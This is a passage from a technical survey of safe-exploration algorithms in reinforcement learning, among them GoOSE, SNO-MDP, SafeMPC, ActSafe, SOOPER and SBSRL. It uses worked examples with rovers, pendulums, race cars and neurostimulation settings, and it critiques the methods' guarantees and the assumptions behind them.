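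GoOSE keeps two sets of states, or of settings in a static problem. To build the pessimistic safe set, it applies SafeMDP's three conditions repeatedly until the set stops growing. To build the optimistic safe set, it does the same with the upper ends of the intervals, so a state s passes the threshold test if some z in the set satisfies

u(z) − L d(s, z) − ε ≥ h.

The pessimistic set contains the states the agent may visit now. The optimistic set contains the states it might still be able to certify as safe, given readings of precision ε, if the safety function took the most favourable values the intervals allow.

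SafeMDP performs only one round of expansion after each reading. If the readings are already enough to certify a chain of m states, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations to add them all, while GoOSE adds them at once. Adding them at once also removes the flaw in SafeMDP's stopping rule seen in the example with a line of five states.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The oracle proposes a decision x* from the optimistic set.
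2. If x* is in the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out, measures the benefit there and passes the result to the oracle.
3. Otherwise GoOSE looks at the states in the optimistic set that it has not certified, and ranks them by a priority. The usual priority is the cost of the cheapest path from the state to x* through the optimistic set, with the lowest cost first.
4. It takes the highest-ranked target that a certified state could show to be safe, considering only certified states whose intervals are still wider than ε. Among the states that could certify the target, it measures safety at the one with the widest interval.
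5. It updates both sets. If x* has entered the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out. If x* has dropped out of the optimistic set, the oracle makes a new proposal. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 3.

For example, suppose an ordinary optimiser proposes 4.0 mA when the clinician has certified settings only up to 3.0 mA. GoOSE directs the clinician to take comfort readings near 3.0 mA until 3.5 mA can be certified, and then near 3.5 mA. If the readings show that 4.0 mA could never be certified from any certified setting, GoOSE rules it out and the optimiser proposes another setting. The clinician never tests other electrodes merely because their safety is uncertain. As in StageOpt, comfort readings and grip tests remain separate, so the patient needs a grip test only at settings the optimiser has proposed.

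When every target has the same priority, GoOSE selects readings as SafeMDP does. The path costs are what direct its exploration towards the goal.

### GoOSE's guarantee

GoOSE makes almost the same assumptions as SafeMDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state that the agent visits is safe. GoOSE needs at most t* safety readings, whatever the priorities. The formula for t* is the same as SafeMDP's, but GoOSE uses a newer result for the width of the intervals, √β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)). In the line of five states, with B = 2 and an information term γ of 1, t* is about 4,400 readings, which is still far too many for three reachable states but much lower than SafeMDP's bound of more than four million.

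The theorem does not prove that GoOSE needs fewer readings than a full survey. If the oracle's requests covered every location on the map, GoOSE would have to explore all of it. The savings depend on the oracle's requests and the priorities chosen, so only experiments can show how large they are.

A corollary is that a deterministic oracle's executed proposals are the same ones it would have made with a fixed safe set from the start. The oracle therefore keeps any performance guarantee it had, apart from at most t* safety readings. The short proof works for an oracle such as GP-UCB, which picks the option with the highest score, because removing options it would not have picked does not change its choice. If an oracle's choice depends on which other options are available, its early proposals could differ from those it would make with the final set.

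### How much exploration GoOSE saves

In the static setting, Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, with GP-UCB as its oracle, to SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables. GoOSE converged faster, and by a wider margin in two dimensions, where the safe region has a longer boundary and the other methods spend more trials along it.

These tests used the same function for benefit and safety, which favours GoOSE because the best setting is then also the safest. That setting lies well away from the threshold, so readings along the boundary are mostly wasted. For a patient, the strongest grip may come from an amplitude just below the pain limit, and GoOSE would have to explore near that limit as well. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) used GoOSE, with the same kind of oracle, as a baseline.

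In the MDP experiments, the agent had to find a safe path to a fixed goal, so it needed no oracle. On 800 artificial grids, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many readings as GoOSE to find a first path. Turchetta and colleagues then used maps of 16 places on Mars, with 10-metre squares and four start and goal pairs per map. The table gives averages as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
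|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings and much less computing time than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which solves two MDPs at every step. But GoOSE's exploration route had about 18 times the travel cost. GoOSE chooses the most useful reading regardless of distance, while SafeExpOpt-MDP accounts for travel. Turchetta and colleagues say GoOSE could do the same by giving distant states a lower priority.

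SafeExpOpt-MDP is not guaranteed to reach the goal, even when a safe path exists. Turchetta and colleagues do not report how often it failed. GoOSE eventually finds the shortest path within the region it can certify as safe.

The rover in these tests also started with a Gaussian process that the researchers had tuned for each site, using 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations. They suggest that satellite images could supply such data in practice. Collecting the equivalent for a new patient would require trying settings at random.

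### SNO-MDP: safety first, then reward

SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal MDP") applies StageOpt's two stages to an MDP. In the first stage, the agent expands the safe set as SafeMDP does, travelling to the expander with the widest safety interval and recording both safety and reward on the way. In the second stage, it stops expanding the safe set and plans within it, using an optimistic reward estimate like GP-UCB's. Separating the stages simplifies planning because uncertainty about safety no longer matters once the safe set is fixed.

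Wachi and Sui's first theorem extends SafeMDP's guarantee to this setting. Its bound on exploration time is measured in moves instead of readings, so it has an extra factor of D, the time the best route takes between the two states farthest apart. On an open grid of 40 by 30 squares, D is 68.

The second theorem supplies what SafeExpOpt-MDP lacked, a guarantee about reward. Let t* now be the number of moves that the first theorem allows for exploration. The theorem states that, with high probability, at all but t* time steps the agent's policy has a value of at least V* − ε_V. Here V* is the best value achievable within the region that the agent can certify to a chosen precision, and

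ε_V = V_max (Δ + Σ/R_max).

R_max is the largest possible reward per step, V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible discounted total, Δ is the allowed probability of a safety failure, and Σ measures the remaining uncertainty about the reward. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, the safety term alone allows a shortfall of 5 out of a maximum of 100.

The guarantee holds for "all but t* time steps", which excludes the whole first stage. If exploration takes 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of it is weighted by 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, from the start. An agent could therefore lose nearly all the discounted reward available at the start and still satisfy the theorem. The guarantee is useful for a machine that will work for years after a survey, but much less useful for a course of thirty treatment sessions.

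The proof also assumes, without justification, that after t* steps the uncertainty about the reward is at most Σ at every state, where Σ shrinks as the total number of steps grows. The corresponding lemma in the GoOSE paper counts only the readings taken at the state itself. SNO-MDP's first stage visits states that help to expand the safe set, so it may never go near some states certified as safe, and their reward can remain as uncertain as at the start. The agent will go to those states in the second stage because its reward estimate is optimistic, but the theorem does not count the steps this takes. This does not matter if the reward varies smoothly enough for the first stage to reveal it everywhere.

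### When exploration may stop early

A full survey can take far longer than the reward justifies. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test, ES² (for "early stopping of exploration of safety"), which the agent performs after each round of exploration. It builds a comparison MDP on the optimistic safe set, with two kinds of reward:

- in a certified state, the lower end of the reward interval;
- in a state that is not certified but might be safe, the upper end.

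This deliberately favours unexplored states. The agent finds the best policy for the comparison MDP and collects in a set Y every state to which this policy would move it from a certified state. If Y lies entirely within the certified set, the agent stops exploring, because the best policy stays within that set even when the rewards favour leaving it. The agent then optimises its reward within Y.

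A small example shows that stopping in this way does not always preserve near-optimality, although a third theorem states that it does. Suppose that the agent has certified two neighbouring squares, A and B, and can stay on either or move between them. The true rewards are 0.6 at A and 0.9 at B, and the agent's reward intervals are 0.5 to 0.7 at A and 0.1 to 1.0 at B. An uncertified square C next to B has a reward of at most 0.4. In the comparison MDP, A is worth 0.5, B 0.1 and C 0.4. The best policy in that MDP goes to A and stays there, so Y contains only A and the test passes. The agent then optimises over Y alone and never discovers that B is better.

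The error in the proof is the assumption that the truly best next state always belongs to Y. Letting the agent optimise over all certified states would solve the problem in this example. More generally, the rule is sound when the agent already knows the rewards in certified states accurately. If every reward interval in those states has width at most w, the best policy within Y falls short of the optimum by at most w/(1 − γ). This also requires the optimistic set to contain every state that could still turn out to be safe.

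ES² can be slow to stop exploring because it treats every state in the optimistic set as though it will prove safe. Wachi and Sui's more practical version, P-ES², multiplies the value of moving to a state by the estimated probability p that the state is safe. With the remaining probability, the plan ends in an imaginary state that never yields reward. A route through three states with p = 0.5 each therefore keeps an eighth of its value.

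P-ES² has no guarantee of near-optimality, partly because its formula applies the risk afresh at every step, even though a square that is safe today is safe tomorrow. Suppose an uncertain square yields 1 per step, with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Its expected value to an agent that stays there is 0.9 × 100 = 90, but the formula gives 0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 8.3. This underestimate makes the agent stop exploring too soon. The average model that Moldovan and Abbeel rejected has the same fault, but there the result was too optimistic. Neither stopping rule affects safety as long as the agent stays on certified squares.

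### Tests of SNO-MDP

Wachi and Sui built a simulated environment, GP-Safety-Gym, in which colour represents reward and height represents safety. On random grids of 20 by 20 squares, SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward after it moved to the second stage. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region far enough. P-ES² reached a high reward sooner than ES². The agents could observe the safety and reward of neighbouring squares as well as their own, which made the task easier than if they had to enter a square to measure it.

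For the second test, Wachi and Sui used a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with a smooth, randomly generated reward. They measured the reward collected over the whole run, including exploration, as a fraction of what an agent with full knowledge would collect.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
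| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, even though only SNO-MDP has a near-optimality theorem. SNO-MDP's whole advantage in this test came from stopping early, and the version with no theorem had the best result. The difference between 0.81 and 0.78 means little because the results cover a single area and have no reported spread.

None of the methods took an unsafe action in either test, so the experiments show differences in efficiency but not in safety.

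### A large safe plain with no reward

A small map illustrates the differences. A rover stands at a junction. Fifty safe squares lie to the west, E1, E2 and E3 lie to the east, and N1 and N2 lie to the north. Each step on E3 earns 1, each step on N2 earns 0.5, and all other squares earn nothing. The rover can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square, and every move is reversible. It knows the rewards in advance, so it only has to learn which squares are safe. So far it has certified the junction and the first square in each direction as safe.

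Readings on a safe square can certify the next one, except perhaps at E1. In the open version of the map, E1's safety value is high enough to certify E2. In the blocked version, its safety value is 0.5, with h = 0 and L = 1, so E1 is safe but no reading there can certify E2. Readings elsewhere don't show whether E2 is safe.

| Method | Open version | Blocked version |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | Goes straight to E3 | Waits at E1 forever |
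| GoOSE | Goes straight to E3 | Gives up on E3 and goes to N2 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | Surveys the whole plain, then goes to E3 | Surveys the whole plain, then goes to N2 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | Surveys until it has certified E3 | Surveys the whole plain, then goes to N2 |

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, SafeExpOpt-MDP gives E1 a score of 4.5, the junction 4.05 and N1 about 3.65, so the rover moves to E1 and takes readings there. In the open version, these readings soon certify E2 and the rover moves on. In the blocked version, E2 remains uncertain, which keeps the score of E1 at 4.5 however many readings the rover takes. The rover never goes to N2, although a reading at N1 would certify it.

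GoOSE avoids this trap because its optimistic set includes only states that could eventually be certified as safe, starting from those already certified. As soon as the upper bound at E1 falls below 1 + ε, both E2 and E3 drop out of the set and the oracle proposes N2.

SNO-MDP uses the ES² test to decide when to stop exploring, but not where to explore. In the open version, the rover still travels to whichever expander has the widest interval, so it may cross much of the plain before it certifies E3. In the blocked version, the test never passes. SNO-MDP builds each new optimistic set from the previous one, so once E2 is included, it stays in as long as its own upper bound is at least h. The comparison plan keeps heading for E3, and exploration ends only when the ordinary precision rule is met. The rover must then plan within the certified set. However, the printed algorithm has it plan within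 Y in every case, and here Y contains E2, so the rover could drive onto E2 even though nobody has shown it to be safe.

GoOSE does best on this map partly because the plain is known to be empty. Without that knowledge, an oracle like GP-UCB would also propose squares on the plain, since their reward might be high, and GoOSE would certify them one after another. A few readings would rule out the plain if the reward model treats rewards as similar over twenty squares, but the rover would have to visit most of it if the model lets them vary from one square to the next. In that case, SNO-MDP's survey would be less wasteful, because it records the reward along the way.

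## 2017–2026: When the effects of actions are unknown

SafeMDP and its successors can verify a way back because they have a map that gives the result of every action. Without such a map, knowing which states are safe is not enough to guarantee a return. Suppose that, in the line of five states, the agent has certified states 2 and 3 as safe, but the action that should take it from 3 back to 2 might move it forward to 4 instead. The agent then doesn't know whether it can return. More readings of the safety function would not help, because they don't show where an action leads.

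The agent therefore has to learn the transition model too, and can only do so by taking actions whose results are uncertain. A return that takes several steps is even harder to plan, because an error in predicting the first step also affects the predictions for all later ones.

### How errors compound over three steps

Consider a controller that balances a pole. The tilt x, in degrees, changes according to

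x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t + g(x_t),

where u_t is the controller's correction and g is an unknown disturbance. An uncorrected tilt grows by a fifth at each step. From earlier measurements, the controller predicts that g is 0 when the pole is upright, with an error of at most 1 degree. Away from upright the prediction is less reliable, since g can change by up to 0.3 degrees per degree of tilt.

The pole starts exactly upright, and the plan is to make no corrections. After one step, the tilt is at most 1 degree. In the second step, that tilt can grow to 1.2 degrees, the disturbance can be 0.3 degrees larger because the pole is no longer upright, and the original error of 1 degree applies again, so the tilt is at most 2.5 degrees. After the third step, it is at most 1.5 × 2.5 + 1 = 4.75 degrees.

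| Step | Largest tilt without corrections | Largest tilt with u = −0.9x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.96 |

Without corrections, the bound reaches 113 degrees by the tenth step and is useless for planning. If the controller measures the tilt at each step and corrects 0.9 degrees for every degree of tilt, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.6 and the bound never exceeds 2.5 degrees. If a tilt of more than 4 degrees is unsafe, the controller can certify three steps ahead only if its plan includes the corrections.

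### Certifying a whole region one step at a time

Control theory can guarantee a system's long-term behavior without predicting it far ahead. A Lyapunov function v is zero at a target state, such as the upright position, and positive everywhere else. If the system moves from every state with v(x) ≤ c to a state with a lower v, it never leaves this set and eventually settles at the target. The set is then part of the policy's region of attraction, all the states from which the policy brings the system back to the target. The condition covers only one step, but it must hold for every state in the set.

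For the pole, let v(x) = x² and keep the correction of −0.9x. Suppose the controller can predict the disturbance to within 0.1x², which is very accurate near upright and poor far from it. The next tilt is then at most 0.3|x| + 0.1x². This is less than |x| for any tilt below 7 degrees, so every such tilt keeps shrinking. If more measurements halve the error, the certified region extends to 14 degrees.

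*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) showed how to learn the size of this region through experiments on the real system without leaving it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, added a policy that improves along the way. They start with a rough model of the system and use a GP to learn its errors. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

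1. Adjust the policy to perform better under the current model, with a penalty wherever v might not decrease.
2. Find the largest c for which v is certain to decrease throughout the set v(x) ≤ c. The algorithm checks this on a grid, with a margin for the states between grid points.
3. Among the states and actions that would keep the next state inside this set even in the worst case, choose the pair with the most uncertain result.
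4. Drive the system to that state, try the action and update the GP.

The action in step 4 may be one that the policy would never choose, because the policy can bring the system back afterwards. The current policy serves as the backup controller, and its safe range grows as the model improves.

With high probability, the system stays within the region of attraction throughout learning. An idealised version of the algorithm also certifies the largest region that the given Lyapunov function and measurement precision allow. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics, a fully observable state, a norm bound on the model's errors and an initial policy that stabilises the system near the target.

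Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, using a small neural network as the policy. The initial model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 grid points, while a drone with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴. The algorithm must also be able to drive the system to any state in the region before trying the chosen action.

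### Plans that end in a known safe set

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) predict several steps ahead in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. Model predictive control means planning a short sequence of actions, carrying out only the first and then planning again. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. The plans include corrections like those in the table's right-hand column, because Koller and colleagues found that the ellipsoids quickly grow too large without them.

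Every ellipsoid must lie within the safety limits, and the last must lie within a terminal safe set, where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If SafeMPC finds no acceptable new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The system therefore always has a certified plan for returning to the terminal safe set, and the safety guarantee holds with a single probability over the entire period of operation.

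Suppose the terminal set for the pole contains all tilts up to 3 degrees. No three-step plan without corrections can qualify, because the final tilt is uncertain by 4.75 degrees either way. With corrections, the uncertainty is 1.96 degrees, so the planned final tilt can be anywhere within 1.04 degrees of upright.

A longer plan lets the system move further from the terminal set but accumulates more uncertainty. Koller and colleagues compared plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum. One-step plans soon stopped yielding much information, because the pendulum could never be more than one step outside the terminal set. Four steps worked best, and five made the algorithm too cautious at the start. The proof covers safety during learning, but it does not show that SafeMPC explores everything it safely could or finds a near-optimal policy.

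### Practising a move elsewhere

In a finite MDP, an agent may be able to learn what a risky move (a state together with an action) does by practising a similar move in a safe place, as in the algorithm by Roderick and colleagues. For example, a rover could learn how far it slides on sand by driving over the same kind of sand in the middle of a safe plain. The agent must be given a distance Δ between any two moves, which limits how much their results can differ.

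The algorithm starts with the moves at the edge of the safe set that the agent needs to make on the way to its goal. If the uncertainty in the estimated result of such a move exceeds a tolerance τ/2, the agent practises safe moves within a distance of τ/4 of the uncertain move. Otherwise, the algorithm works out where the move could lead and examines the moves available there in the same way, looking for a way back to the safe set. Once practice has reduced the error for a similar safe move to τ/4, the error for the uncertain move is at most τ/4 + τ/4 = τ/2, which is low enough for the algorithm to examine where that move could lead.

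This makes exploration safe and limits it to what the agent needs to practise for the goal. But the guarantee depends on the distances being right, and they may be wrong when two patches of sand look identical to the rover but differ in depth.

### Stopping instead of returning

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) poses the generalised safe exploration problem, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping the safety cost of each action at or below a threshold b_h, which may change from one step h to the next. A changing threshold can enforce a limit on the total safety cost of a run. If the limit is 10 and the agent's actions so far add up to 7, the threshold for its next action is 3.

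The paper's algorithm, MASE, lets the agent choose only actions that it can certify for the current threshold. If a state offers no such action, the agent makes an emergency stop before any harm occurs and receives a penalty for the move that brought it there, so it learns to avoid such states. Early in learning, when the agent is still very uncertain, it often stops even though a safe action exists, and so receives unwarranted penalties.

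An agent that can stop anywhere does not need a way back, so it never has to predict a whole return journey. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, consider the assumption that an agent can stop anywhere restrictive, because the emergency stop can in effect stop time in any state. The assumption suits some systems, such as a stimulator that a clinician can switch off at any moment, much better than others, such as a helicopter, whose pilot cannot switch off the engine in mid-air.

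### Continuous systems with known dynamics

SafeMDP has to divide a rover's continuous terrain into squares. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction. Like SafeMDP, its method needs a model of how the system moves and learns only which states are safe. It therefore does not solve the problem of unknown transitions, but it shows what exploration guarantees are possible in continuous spaces.

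The agent must still be able to reach each place safely and return, but it has more choice about where to measure. Prajapat and colleagues prove that any such place will do if its confidence interval is at least ε wide, so the agent can choose one nearby instead of crossing the map to the most uncertain expander. The number n of such measurements satisfies

n / (β γ) ≤ C / ε²,

with the same C as before. SafeMDP's bound also multiplies the right-hand side by the number of safely reachable states. For a noise level of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 173 in the new bound. In SafeMDP's bound it would be nearly 1.5 million if the rover could reach all 8,400 squares of the Martian test area.

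The SageMPC algorithm explores only as far as a given goal requires and replans whenever it learns something new. In simulation, it steered a car safely through unknown obstacles.

### ActSafe: a safe set of policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) returned to unknown dynamics and certified whole policies instead of states. The agent learns in episodes, each starting afresh, and a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most d.

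GPs supply confidence intervals for the next state, and every transition model that fits within them counts as plausible. The pessimistic cost P(π′) of a policy π′ is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. A new policy π joins the safe set if some π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the cost can rise because the two policies choose different actions. This is SafeOpt's rule for neighbouring settings, applied to policies. ActSafe first runs the safe policies with the most uncertain results, which improves the model and enlarges the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

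ActSafe needs at least one policy known to be safe, but no separate backup controller. As and colleagues prove that every episode meets the cost limit with high probability and that the final policy is near-optimal after a finite number of episodes. They believe this was the first such result for model-based learning in continuous spaces.

But the rule for admitting new policies allows only tiny changes. Suppose that an episode has 100 steps with a cost of up to 1 each, the Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. If two policies' actions differ by 0.001 in every state, D is about 100, the highest total cost any policy could have. Finding the worst plausible model is also intractable in general. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that practical versions use heuristics instead, so the original guarantees no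 longer apply. The large-scale version by As and colleagues learned to control simulated systems from camera images. They report significantly fewer violations than with other methods, which is weaker than what the theorem guarantees.

### Two successors and a race car

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, uses a conservative policy from a simulator or earlier data as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the fallback policy. The agent may take the action only if the sum is below the budget d. For example, with a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and an estimate of 5, the sum is 9, so the agent may take the action. If the cost then rises to 5 and the estimate to 5.5, the sum is 10.5, so the fallback policy chooses the next action instead.

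SOOPER bases its estimate on the average model and adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty, to avoid searching for the worst model. The agent plans its policy in a simulation that ends whenever the fallback would have to step in, and it then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback would still earn. The agent therefore learns to keep control where it can do better than the fallback.

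ActSafe's theorem allows arbitrarily poor performance before the final policy. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the ordinary reward, so it learns the task and enlarges the safe set at the same time. Wendl and colleagues prove that its average shortfall per episode tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. The safety guarantee covers every episode and, as in ActSafe, limits expected cost.

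Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The algorithm sent the car 60 commands a second, and the fallback policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the fallback's reward, and they report that the car met the cost limit throughout learning.

Vignola and colleagues check many models instead of searching for the worst one. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models at random from the GP and requires a policy to meet the cost limit, with a safety margin, under all of them. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth, and a policy that is safe under that model is then safe in reality. The agent maximises reward, but each episode must yield a minimum amount of information. Learning ends when no safe policy would yield that much.

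With high probability, every episode meets the cost limit, and the final policy is near-optimal among those that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. SBSRL needs an initial policy that is safe under every model that seems plausible at the start. The guarantee also requires a very large number of models, M. For a system with four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.4 billion models if, for each variable, a random draw has a 5 per cent chance of staying as close to the initial model as the theorem requires. Vignola and colleagues accept that the number can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

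In simulated tasks with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. In three repetitions with the race car, SBSRL started from recordings of real drives, improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while checking only the average led to higher costs. The cost in this test was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the limit did not forbid touching a tyre.

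These tests are encouraging because they took place on a fast machine with delayed controls and measurements. But both teams used groups of neural networks instead of GPs on the car, and the theorems cover such models only if their uncertainty estimates are reliable. The tests were also repeated only a few times. Even if all five SOOPER runs met the limit, this would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45 per cent per run.

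### Learning the probability of harm directly

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) avoids step-by-step prediction in another way. Its method applies to systems under continuous random disturbance, such as a drone in turbulent air. It runs each control program many times and records the system's state over time. From these runs it estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region and the probability that it ends in a region from which someone can reset it. A kernel method similar to a GP extends both estimates to untried programs. Among the programs for which both probabilities are high even after allowing for estimation error, the method next runs the one with the most uncertain estimates.

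The method requires no initial model of the system, but it requires one control program known to be safe and one known to end in the reset region. It also needs smooth dynamics and bounds on the norms of the two probability functions. The guarantee holds during learning, and afterwards the method can certify programs for regular use.

Safety here means that the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. This is weaker than requiring a whole run to stay in the safe region with that probability. For example, if a run is equally likely to take any of ten courses, and each course is outside the safe region during a different tenth of the time, then the system is safe with probability 0.9 at every moment, but every run leaves the safe region at some point.

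For a sufficiently smooth system, the theory of Brogat-Motte and colleagues also assumes roughly N³ runs of each program when the method tries N programs, so trying 1,000 programs would require a billion runs of each. In their experiment with a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions, they tried 1,000 programs but estimated probabilities from 200 runs.

With a strict limit of ε = 0.1, the mean squared error of the safety predictions for randomly chosen programs was 0.70, out of a possible maximum of 1. Without a limit, it was 0.002. The strict version had explored only a small part of the possible programs. Kernel methods of this kind tend to predict a safety probability near zero for programs far from those already explored. If this model does the same, its errors are large but cautious, because it underestimates how safe those programs are.

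### Correcting each action

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and Jain, 2026) aims to enforce limits at every step rather than on expected cost. It uses a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and replaces any action that could make this function negative with a permitted one. To do this, it learns a model of the system in which doubling an action doubles its effect, and it widens the safety margin where the model's predictions are uncertain. The model is learned from data collected beforehand, so someone must already have operated the system safely enough to collect them.

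*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses a model of the same form but learns it during exploration. It sets the safety margin by adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin according to the size of the model's recent errors. The tests were in simulation. As and colleagues object in general to methods that correct actions, because the corrections can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, so that the agent may never find a good policy.

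*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies where exploration should end. A better model lets the agent certify a larger safe zone, and a larger zone lets it collect data for a better model. The paper's method, SEE, alternates between enlarging the zone and improving the model until neither can improve further. The paper proves that the zone never shrinks, the model never becomes less certain, and the process converges.

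### Does a backup controller assume the hard part?

Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms for constrained MDPs are safe only once they have finished learning. The methods in the table are all claimed to provide some form of safety during learning, but each needs something to start from.

| Method | What the guarantee covers during learning | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Every step | A policy that stabilises a small region; a Lyapunov function |
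| SafeMPC | Every step | A backup controller and its safe set |
| Roderick and colleagues | Every step | A safe set; distances between moves |
| MASE | Every step | An emergency stop that always works |
| SageMPC | Every moment | The dynamics; a safe set to return to |
| ActSafe | Expected cost of each episode | At least one safe policy |
| SOOPER | Expected cost of each episode | A fallback policy |
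| SBSRL | Expected cost of each episode | A policy safe under all initially plausible models |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Probability of safety at each moment | One safe program; one that permits a reset |

One objection is that anyone with a reliable backup controller has already solved the hard part of the problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues raised this point in 2017 against earlier methods that relied on backup policies for the whole state space, because it was unclear where such policies would come from. Koller and colleagues concede that a suitable controller and safe set are difficult to find for general systems. In their experiment, they derived the safe set from the pendulum's true region of attraction, which nobody would know for a real machine with unknown dynamics.

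One reply is that the backup need only work in a small region, such as near a resting point, where a model that is wrong about large movements may still be accurate. Koller and colleagues give the example of a simple controller that keeps a car near the centre of its lane at low speed, which is far easier to design than one that corners fast. The backup can also perform poorly, as in the race-car experiment, where SOOPER doubled the backup's reward. Every such method needs some kind of safe seed.

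These replies work well for Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, which starts with a small region and extends it, but less well for SOOPER. SOOPER's proof assumes that the fallback's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy in every state, including states that the agent reaches only by exploring. The fallback may earn little reward, but it must be excellent at avoiding harm. A simulator can supply such a policy only if someone knows how far the simulator may differ from reality.

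Brogat-Motte and colleagues require only one safe program and one that permits a reset, but they supplied more in their experiment. They ended every program with a hand-designed controller that steered the vehicle back towards its starting point, and they limited the controls to keep the vehicle within the safe region.

The assumption of a reset deserves as much scrutiny as the backup controller. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL start each episode afresh, which for the race car means someone puts it back at the start. They take for granted the return to the start that Moldovan and Abbeel sought to guarantee. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both call learning without resets an open problem. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give the example of a batch chemical reactor, which an operator can often reset only before irreversible reactions begin. Medical treatment that permanently changes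 a patient also rules out a reset.

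## 1999–2026: Satisfying several criteria at once

Most of the methods described so far protect against one kind of harm. SafeMDP, GoOSE and SNO-MDP each have a single safety function, and ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL each have a single cost budget. A patient needs protection against several harms at once, such as pain and exhaustion. A method can require every safety function to meet its threshold at every step, or it can limit the expected total of each harm over the whole course of treatment. The same plan can satisfy one of these requirements and violate the other.

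### One way back for all the limits

In the static setting, an algorithm can test each safety function separately and keep the settings that pass every test. In an MDP, separate tests still work for the thresholds but fail for returnability. Suppose treatment can take a patient from a safe home state to state x, and two routes lead back, one through state p and one through state q. Comfort and energy must both stay at or above 0.

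| State | Comfort | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 2 | 2 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| p | −1 | 2 |
| q | 2 | −1 |

The patient can return from x through q if only the comfort limit applies, and through p if only the energy limit applies. An algorithm that ran SafeMDP's return test separately for each criterion would therefore allow x, even though the patient could then get home only by violating one of the limits.

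The correct test combines the criteria before it looks for a route. If C₁ and C₂ are the states certified for comfort and energy, the algorithm should compute R̄^ret(C₁ ∩ C₂, S). The intersection of R̄^ret(C₁, S) and R̄^ret(C₂, S) can be larger than this set, as it is here. Wachi and Sui define returnability for one safety function, but their definition works for any set of certified states, so an algorithm can apply it to C₁ ∩ C₂. The search takes no longer than before. But each added criterion can exclude even states that satisfy it, because it rules out the routes that lead away from them.

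The same reasoning applies to backup controllers. A controller that prevents pain and another that prevents exhaustion don't together make a backup that prevents both, because the patient can follow only one at a time. Moldovan and Abbeel encountered a different form of this problem, in which each of two possible worlds had a return policy but no single policy worked in both.

Costs can also be limited at every step when the transition model is unknown. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excessive cost at another. The paper assumes only that a safe policy exists from the initial state, not that it is known. In exchange, the learner may exceed the limits while it explores, and the aim is to keep the total excess small.

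### Altman's linear programme

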